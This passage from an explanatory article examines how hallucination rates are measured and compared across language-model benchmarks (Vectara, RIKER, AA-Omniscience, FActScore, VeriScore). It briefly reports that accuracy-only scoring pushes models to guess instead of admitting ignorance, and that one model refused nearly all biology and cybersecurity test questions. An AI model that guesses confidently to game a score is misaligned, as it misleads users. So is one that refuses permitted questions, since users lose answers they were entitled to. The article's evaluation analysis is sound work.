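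There is good evidence that the choice of articles affects measured hallucination rates. On the new leaderboard, where every model gets the same instructions and is checked by the same detector, rates are consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and they generally rise with length. But the detector may also raise more false alarms on long technical articles.

Separating these causes would take a few extra runs. Vectara could have each model summarize both sets of articles under both sets of instructions, then score all four batches of summaries with both detectors. This would give eight rates per model, and comparing two that differ only in the articles, the instructions or the detector would show the effect of that change. Some of the scoring needs no new summaries, because Vectara has published the ones from the old board.

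Without those runs, figures from the two boards aren't comparable. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on the new board is 13.6%, five times the 2.6% that the old board gave a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most or all of the difference could come from the protocol.

The leaderboard covered more than 100 models as of May 2026, according to DEV.co. Its articles ranged from 50 to 24,000 words, and Vectara kept them private so that developers could not tune models to them.

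### Longer documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tests the effect of length more cleanly, using a method called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented facts, then uses templates to write documents from them. It also generates the questions from the database, so it has every correct answer and can grade by fixed rules, without a judge. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), which introduced the method, gives the example of a question about the monthly rent in a particular lease.

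Some of the questions are traps. They are about a person or company that does not appear in any of the documents, or about a detail missing from a particular document. The correct response is that the answer is unknown, and the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that the model gets wrong.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) with documents totalling 32,000 tokens. He tested 26 of them at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000, dropping models that don't support the longer inputs. He ran each configuration eight times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 172 billion tokens. The table shows fabrication rates for seven of the 11 models tested at every length.

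| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

GLM 4.6 ties for the lowest rate of the 11 models at 32,000 tokens and has the highest at 200,000. Qwen3 4B, a very small model, rises from seventh place to second because the others get worse, while its own rate barely changes. A buyer who wants to give a model 200,000 tokens of contracts would learn very little from a ranking at 32,000.

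These figures are somewhat low, because Roig reports each model at the temperature that gave it the lowest rate. They also come from template-generated documents, and nobody has repeated the experiment with another method. Still, a jump from 7% to 70% is much too large for either problem to explain easily.

### Questions that have no answer

Roig's results also show how much depends on the share of trap questions. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 4 Maverick got 3.3% of the ordinary questions about a single document wrong, while GLM 4.5 Air got 8.5% wrong. On trap questions Maverick failed 28.1% of the time and GLM only 3.4%. If a share *u* of a test's questions are traps, a model's overall error rate is

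(1 − *u*) × error rate on ordinary questions + *u* × error rate on trap questions

With these figures, the mixture decides which model looks better:

| Share of trap questions | GLM 4.5 Air | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 15.7% |

The models' ranking reverses when about 18% of the questions are traps. Roig argues that the many document question-answering tests without traps give false reassurance about models like Maverick. That seems right for any product whose users can't know in advance what the documents contain. A test made up mostly of traps is also flawed, because a model could do well on it by declining to answer almost every question.

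### Temperature and serving software

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero because they expect more accurate and more repeatable answers. Roig tested 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and found that overall accuracy was highest at zero in 60% of them. Fabrication was lowest at one of the three higher settings in 53% of the combinations, and he concludes that raising the temperature reduces fabrication for most models.

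The 53% figure gives no general reason to raise the temperature, because it compares a temperature of zero with the best of three alternatives. If all four settings were equally good and equally noisy, zero would be best only about a quarter of the time, but it was best 47% of the time. The effects are also mostly small. At 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between a model's best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

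Temperature had a much larger effect on whether models finished their answers. With long inputs and a temperature of zero, some models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. At 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at a temperature of zero and 2% at a temperature of 1. Evaluators have to decide how to score these unfinished responses, which a test with short documents would rarely produce.

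Evaluators can't always hold the temperature fixed. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) ran models at their providers' default temperatures, and one of them, Kimi K2.6, rejects requests to set the temperature to zero.

The software that runs the model can also affect the measured rate. Roig got nearly the same results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, with one exception. At 32,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.4% of the time on Nvidia servers and 14.4% on AMD servers. He suspects the difference came from the serving software, which was about two months older on the AMD machines. At the higher rate, the model would have ranked eighth among the 35 instead of fourth.

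### Web search and reasoning effort

Fan and colleagues found that web search reversed the ranking of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's models kept the same ranking with browsing on and off. OpenAI used open-ended prompts from two public benchmarks. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each response and checked them on the web, whether or not the tested model could browse.

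With and without browsing, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, its predecessor. If browsing lowers both models' error rates by the same proportion, the gap in percentage points shrinks even though the ratio stays the same. The two settings matter to different people, because ChatGPT browses by default but many developers who build on the same models don't give them a browsing tool.

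The same document shows how much the choice of questions can affect the size of an improvement. The table compares o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 on three kinds of material.

| Material | Browsing | Reduction in hallucination rate from o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA's short factual questions | Off | 13% (from 46% to 40% of questions) |
| Prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations | On | 65% |
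| LongFact and FActScore prompts | On or off | Over 80% |

The reduction on the open-ended prompts was over 80% even with browsing off, so browsing can't explain why they differ from SimpleQA. Some of the difference may arise because SimpleQA counts questions and the other two count claims. SimpleQA's questions are also difficult by design, which leaves less room for a model to improve without looking things up. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 answered 55% of them correctly without web search, compared with the 95.1% with search that Fan and colleagues cite.

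Many recent models also let the user set how long they reason before answering. On Vectara's old leaderboard, GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of its summaries at high effort and 4.9% at minimal effort, or about 12 summaries against 41. This difference is enough to move it from 13th place to the lower half of the leaderboard. OpenAI's o4-mini hallucinated in 6.8% of its summaries at low effort, 4.6% at the default and 5.1% at high effort, so more reasoning did not steadily lower the rate, though the last two figures differ by only about four summaries. A hallucination rate for a reasoning model therefore means little without the effort setting.

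### The wording of the request

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, invent more when asked more forcefully. They generated 600 images that lack what the question asks about. Some show a name badge with illegible text, so any name the model gives is invented.

For each image they wrote five prompts of increasing force. The mildest was a yes-or-no question about whether the name was clearly visible. The next was a polite request to attempt a transcription, and the strongest was an order to give the name immediately "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Human annotators marked which answers were made up. For all three models, the rate of made-up answers rose sharply from the mildest prompt to the next. It later fell for every model, but at a different level of force for each. In one example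 the model read an illegible badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" when instructed to transcribe it, but refused the harshest demand, citing privacy.

In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with nine models and 800 images, using fixed rules to identify invented content. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate rose from 23% with the mildest prompt to 42% with the strongest, and DeepSeek-VL-7B's rose from 39% to 64%. InternVL2.5-8B's stayed between 14% and 15%. The gap between InternVL and Qwen therefore grew from about 9 percentage points to about 27 on the same images.

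Gemma-4-E4B had the oddest pattern, with 1.5% at the mildest level, 13.5% in the middle and 0.1% at the strongest. These figures need some caution because they imply an average of at least 3% over the five levels, while the paper's stated average is 2.05%.

The prompts differed in more than tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only thing that varied. A yes-or-no question about whether a name is visible is a different task from transcribing the name. For the images with a missing object, the two most forceful prompts also tell the model to answer "present" when in doubt, and a model that obeys will have a higher rate whatever the tone. The researchers' automatic check confirmed only 717 of the 800 images as meeting the design, so a few of the supposed inventions may be correct readings. The experiments show that the wording of a request can move a rate by 20 points or more,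 but not how much of that change is due to tone.

The same applies to the instructions in an ordinary text benchmark. Vectara's new prompt gives the model an exact sentence to use if it can't summarize a passage. The same model may invent more in a product whose instructions don't give it that option.

### Matching the test to the use

The most direct way to get a relevant rate is to sample real requests and run the model as the product will, with the same instructions, search tools, reasoning effort and typical document length. The company with the Paris assistant could draw a few hundred questions at random from its logs, keeping the confused ones and those the guidebook can't answer. If tourists usually ask several questions in a row, the test should include such sequences, since Fan and colleagues found that rates change over a conversation.

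A company without logs can reweight published results if the evaluator reports them by type of material. Vectara's new collection is split almost evenly between simple and complex articles. Suppose a model hallucinates on 4% of the simple articles and 16% of the complex ones, for an overall rate of about 10%. A company whose documents are 90% simple should expect a rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 16%, or 5.2%. Reweighting also helps with questions that are rare but dangerous to get wrong, such as those about drug doses. An evaluator can include many of them to measure their hallucination rate precisely, then weight them by how often they actually occur when calculating the overall rate.

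Even well-matched material becomes less useful for comparing models once most of them do almost perfectly on it. On Vectara's old board, 22 models had hallucination rates between 1% and 2%, a range of about eight summaries out of 831. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the early days of ChatGPT, ranked just above the much newer GPT-4.1. The order within such a group depends on a few documents and on the detector's mistakes, so readers can learn very little about a model from its rank there.

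Contamination, where a model has seen the test during training, can produce a clear but wrong ranking. Suppose model A would normally get 20% of questions wrong but has memorized the answers to 40% of the test. Its measured error rate is 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. Model B has seen none of the questions and gets 15% wrong, so it looks worse even though it is more reliable on new questions. Adding more questions from the same leaked source wouldn't correct the ranking.

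Keeping the test private, as Vectara now does, makes contamination less likely, but outsiders can't inspect the articles or check the grading. RIKER can instead generate new documents and questions for every round, but this makes rates from different rounds hard to compare. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5's fabrication rate was 0.0% in the original RIKER study and 1.2% in Roig's larger follow-up, while GLM 4.6's was 10.2% in the original and 7.0% in the follow-up. The follow-up rates are those at each model's best temperature.

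## Counting refusals, admissions of ignorance and unclear verdicts

Some responses are neither right nor wrong. A model may say that it doesn't know, decline a question on safety grounds, or write something that the judge cannot classify. Evaluators treat these responses differently, and their choice can change which of two models ranks higher, even when they agree on every grade.

### Three denominators

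Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 500 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 200. Model B gets 300 right and 210 wrong, and abstains on 490. Evaluators commonly divide the number of wrong answers by one of three totals: all the questions, the questions the model attempted, or the questions it did not answer correctly, including abstentions.

| Hallucination rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
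|---|---|---|---|
| Per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% (300 of 1,000) | 21% (210 of 1,000) |
| Per attempt | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 37.5% (300 of 800) | 41.2% (210 of 510) |
| Per miss | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 60% (300 of 500) | 30% (210 of 700) |

Model B looks better per question and per miss, but model A looks better per attempt. The rate per question is the chance that a question gets a false answer. The rate per attempt is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The rate per miss is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

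Comparisons of error rates per attempt are easily changed, because each model chooses which questions to attempt and because easy questions lower the rates. If the evaluator adds 1,000 easy questions that both models answer correctly, model A's rate per attempt falls to 16.7% (300 of 1,800) and model B's to 13.9% (210 of 1,510), so model B now does better on this measure too. The rates per question halve, and model B's stays lower. The rates per miss stay the same because they don't count correct answers in the numerator or the denominator.

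However, the rate per miss can rise when a model improves, and a model with a high rate may rarely be wrong. If model A learns the answers to 100 questions it used to abstain on, it still gives 300 wrong answers but has only 400 misses, so its rate rises from 60% to 75%.

These formulas assume that every question has an answer. On trap questions like Roig's, an abstention counts as a right answer.

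### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the rate per miss. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A language model then sorts the responses into four grades. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The grader also records a hedged guess as not attempted, such as when a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but offers two possible names, one of them correct.

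The benchmark's formula is:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A partial answer therefore lowers the rate just as an abstention does. Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and an index, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The index runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when a model is right and wrong equally often.

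The published figures for four models at the November 2025 launch are enough to calculate all three rates. The per-attempt rates below exclude partial answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

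Of the four models, Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate per question and per miss but the highest per attempt, just above GPT-5's. It often declined to answer, but when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. The invented example shows the same reversal.

Readers can easily mistake the denominator of a published hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that Gemini did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

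In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a new version with 3,000 questions and renamed the index the net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also has a different grading model, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. As of November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader on each measure:

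| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high), 66% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Hallucination rate (per miss) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The disagreement comes from how often the models answer when they are unsure. Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it gives wrong answers to 22% of the questions, or about 69% of those it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. On 100 questions, Fable would give about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly, because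 it is not in the top three on net score.

A new model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that, on the older questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, with a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher.

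### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, which scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI argues that this encourages models to guess. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it names a date, and no chance if it admits ignorance. More generally, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Developers who train and select models for high accuracy will therefore tend to get models that guess when they don't know the answer.

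OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA:

| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

An accuracy leaderboard would rank the older o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lower hallucination rate on all three measures: 26% against 75% per question, 54% against 76% per attempt, and 33% against 99% per question not answered correctly. o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every 100, which gave it 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

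The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. It does not prove that benchmarks caused o4-mini's behaviour, since the models differ in many other ways. The claim that they did rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. OpenAI's accompanying research paper supports one premise of that reasoning. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its rubric may still score that response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

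OpenAI concludes that adding more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this in its Intelligence Index, a composite score for general ability. The index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer. A model that refused every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that answered half the questions correctly and half incorrectly.

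### Penalties for wrong answers

A scoring rule can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, as India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have done. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

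The result is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. In OpenAI's paper, the evaluator instead picks a confidence threshold *t* and sets the penalty at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly lists 2), and a threshold of 90% requires 9.

The size of the penalty can decide which model wins. These are the total scores for models A and B, along with a model that refuses every question:

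| Penalty per wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | −100 | −120 | 0 |
| 3 | −400 | −330 | 0 |
| 9 | −2,200 | −1,590 | 0 |

Model A gives 200 more right answers than model B and 90 more wrong ones, so their order reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 200 ÷ 90, or about 2.2 points. The same division works for any two models when one gives more right answers and more wrong ones. For o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the result is 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04, so a penalty of 0.05 points puts the more cautious model ahead.

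Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon switch places when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of their index could use a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, because with a penalty of 1, a model that refused every question would have placed fourth of the 36 models at launch. With the lower penalty, Fable would score about 57 and Carbon about 56, a difference too small to trust given the rounding in the published figures. Carbon's clear lead on the net score depends on deducting as much for a wrong answer as a right answer earns.

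No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than an admission of ignorance, while someone brainstorming quiz questions may prefer a guess. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that a penalty matched to real harm would be impractical for a general benchmark, and proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions instead. A model could then adjust its caution to each threshold, and the same model could score best at every one. If the threshold is unstated, a model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than one that answers when it is 60% sure, although a hospital might prefer the cautious model. AA-Omniscience's prompt advises models to admit ignorance but doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers.

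An evaluator can also ask the same questions with stated thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, then check whether the model gives fewer but more accurate answers as the threshold rises. OpenAI's paper leaves open whether existing models can do this.

Another approach scores the probabilities that a model assigns to all the answer choices, including an abstention, instead of only its final answer. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) adapted 12 benchmarks to this method and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The method distinguishes a model that splits its probability between two answers from one that assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, but it needs a fixed set of choices and access to the model's probabilities.

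### Refusals on policy grounds

A model may also decline a question because its developer's safety rules forbid an answer. Such a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a gap in its knowledge, but many scoring rules count it as an abstention. Suppose a safety filter blocks 100 questions that model A would have answered correctly. The model now has 400 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 300 abstentions. Its rate per miss improves from 60% to 50%, although it makes as many errors as before and is less useful.

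Some products pass a blocked question to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. The published score therefore reflects answers from both models. This is a sensible way to measure the product, since users also get answers from both, but it measures Fable 5's own knowledge less directly.

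According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5. One included answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The choice matters most in subjects that trigger the safety rules, such as biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable in a test of usefulness, but a hallucination rate should not include them, because a refusal makes no false claim.

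### Verdicts that the judge cannot settle

Unclear verdicts can affect a rate more than abstentions do. The 2026 preprint *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* tested five models on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. A language model acting as judge marked 22.4% of the 3,950 responses as ambiguous. The overall hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending only on how the researchers scored abstentions, policy refusals and ambiguous responses.

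The ambiguous responses account for the whole difference:

8.9% + 22.4% = 31.3%

The low figure treats all of them as sound, and the high figure treats all of them as hallucinations. Leaving them out of the count altogether would give 8.9 ÷ 77.6, or 11.5%. To find out which treatment was closest to the truth, three people checked 100 of the ambiguous responses and judged that 77% were hallucinations that the judge had missed. Applying this share to all the ambiguous responses gives the preprint's preferred estimate:

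8.9% + 0.77 × 22.4% = 26.1%

This is almost three times the lowest rate, so the usual decision to flag only clear errors was badly wrong for this judge and these questions.

The judge found 34% of Llama 70B's responses ambiguous but only 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's, so counting ambiguous responses as sound helped Llama much more. A second judge, a version of Claude, found only 13.7% of all responses ambiguous. The models' order changed five times across the two judges and three scoring rules.

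| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 27.8% |
| Llama 70B | 9.8% | 43.8% |

The preprint calls 26.1% a ground-truth rate, which is too strong. With only 100 checked responses, chance could move the estimate about 2 points either way. The calculation also assumes that the judge's clear verdicts were all correct. If 5% of the responses it passed were hallucinations, the rate would be more than 3 points higher. TruthfulQA's questions have been public since 2021, and the two models in the table are also old. Newer models and judges may produce far fewer ambiguous cases, but the share of unclear verdicts would still be the largest possible gap between the lenient and strict rates per question.

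### Publishing the counts

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing separate counts of right, wrong, abstained and unclear responses, and of any policy refusals and partial answers. This takes almost no extra work, because the judge has already sorted the responses. Vectara does part of this by listing an answer rate beside each model's hallucination rate.

Suppose that a report on 1,000 questions gives 520 right answers, 180 wrong ones, 200 abstentions, 50 policy refusals and 50 unclear responses. If the unclear responses are all attempts at an answer, a reader can calculate every rate under both extreme assumptions about them:

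| Hallucination rate | Unclear responses all right | Unclear responses all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per question | 18.0% (180 of 1,000) | 23.0% (230 of 1,000) |
| Per attempt | 24.0% (180 of 750) | 30.7% (230 of 750) |
| Per miss | 41.9% (180 of 430) | 47.9% (230 of 480) |

If another model's range overlaps with this one, the evaluator should have people check the unclear responses before ranking the two models. Fifty responses are few enough to check in full. If there are several hundred, people can check a separate random sample from each model, because a share such as the preprint's 77% may be right on average but wrong for a particular model.

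The report should also quote any instruction about when to abstain and state the penalty for a wrong answer. A buyer with the counts can then apply a different penalty. For instance, a company that thinks one wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good would score this model at 520 − 3 × 180, or −20, before settling the unclear cases. That is slightly worse than the 0 it would give a model that answered nothing.

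## Counting by claim or by response

Whether evaluators count claims or responses matters most for long answers, such as biographies or travel itineraries, which may contain dozens of claims. Counting claims gives credit for a mostly correct response, but the rate depends on how evaluators split the text into claims. Counting responses tends to make long answers look worse, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

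### Splitting, checking and averaging

Most claim-by-claim evaluations follow a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. The automatic version of the method scores each biography in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
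2. A search step retrieves Wikipedia passages for each statement.
3. Another language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the statement.
4. The evaluator calculates the share of supported statements in each biography, then averages these shares over all the biographies.

The hallucination rate by claim is 100% minus this score. Min and colleagues split the text so finely because a single sentence often mixes true and false information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences had both supported and unsupported pieces. In one of the paper's examples, two biographies score 66.7% and 10.0%, while a rule that fails any text with an error would give both zero.

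The averaging in the last step gives every biography equal weight, regardless of length. Suppose a model writes one biography with 8 wrong claims out of 40 and another with 5 claims, all correct. Averaging the two error rates (20% and 0%) gives 10%, but pooling the claims gives 8 wrong claims out of 45, or 17.8%. Both figures are hallucination rates by claim, so a report should state which method it used.

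FActScore excludes responses in which the model abstained, and it doesn't measure how much information a response contains. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored around 40%. Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims, about 7 supported and 10 unsupported. Vicuna's averaged 46, about 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims with the score.

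### Web search, recall and verifiable claims

SAFE, which checks claims with web searches instead of Wikipedia, uses FActScore's splitting instructions but adds two steps. One rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. The other drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.

SAFE also adds a measure of recall, which is how much of the expected information a response provides. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

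precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The choice of *K* can decide which model wins, as in this invented example:

| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 when *K* is 20 | F1 when *K* is 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise model | 20 | 19 | 95% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
| Wordy model | 60 | 48 | 80% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

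Published scores also depend heavily on *K*. Bang and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4 Turbo's score falls from 95.0 to 66.4 when *K* rises from 64 to 178.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) kept the recall term but changed which claims count. They found that SAFE extracts everything, including opinions ("I am 1000% better") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

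When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, the results supported 55% and contradicted fewer than 3%. The rest were inconclusive, and VeriScore counts them as unsupported.

Song and colleagues set *K* at the median number of claims that the tested models make in each subject area, so adding a few wordy models to the comparison can raise *K* and lower a concise model's score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average VeriScore fell from 56.0 for the June version to 43.5 for the November 2023 version, and Song and colleagues attribute the drop to responses that were about half as long. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets *K* at the median number of supported claims instead, so two published VeriScores may not be comparable even on the same questions.

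### From claims to responses

A simple formula links the two units if errors are independent. When each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being right, and all *n* claims in a response are right with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of responses with at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with a lower error rate by claim can have a higher one by response if it writes more:

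| | Wrong claims | Claims per response | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30 | 45.5% |
| Model B | 4% | 8 | 27.9% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, probably in part because one mistake leads to others. Some questions are also much harder than others. When errors cluster, fewer responses contain an error than the formula predicts for the same number of wrong claims.

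Suppose model A makes no errors on 90% of questions but gets 20% of its claims wrong on the other 10%. Its overall error rate is still 2% of claims. With 30 claims per response, nearly every response to those harder questions contains an error, but only about 10% of all responses do. If model B's errors are independent, model A now does better whether errors are counted by claim or by response.

More generally, suppose every response has *n* claims and a share *p* of all claims are wrong. The share of responses with an error can be as low as *p*, if every claim in each flawed response is wrong. It can be as high as *n* × *p* (up to 100%), if the errors are spread across as many responses as possible. For model A, the range is 2% to 60%. A reader cannot calculate the rate by response from the rate by claim without knowing how the errors cluster.

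### OpenAI's two measures

The GPT-5 system card gives both kinds of rate for prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. These are the figures from OpenAI's chart:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
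| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Among the older models, o3's error rate is 0.2 points lower than GPT-4o's by claim but 1.4 points higher by response. Response length could explain this, because the figures imply about 8.8 claims per response for o3 and 7.8 for GPT-4o. o3's errors may also have been more serious, which would raise only its rate by response, since OpenAI counts minor and major errors by claim but only major ones by response.

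The reversal could also be due to chance. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of responses. If OpenAI had graded 1,000 separate responses from each model, the standard error of the 1.4-point gap would be about 1.8 points.

The formula predicts that about 70% of o3's responses would contain some error, whereas 22.0% contained a major one. The clustering of errors and the exclusion of minor ones would both lower the second figure, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributes.

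The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. From o3 to the reasoning version of GPT-5, the rate falls 65% when counted by claim and 78% when counted by response. From GPT-4o to the fast version of GPT-5, it falls 26% by claim and 44% by response.

### The same biographies split seven ways

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the splitting step matters. They took 6,000 biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of 12 models, and split them into claims using seven methods. They used the same biographies and checking model for each method.

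| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that match the original sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, with very fine claims | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's method with fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt, a program based on grammar | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| FActScore's examples with different instructions | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's method | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
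| Language model given each sentence's grammar | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE, with coarse claims | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

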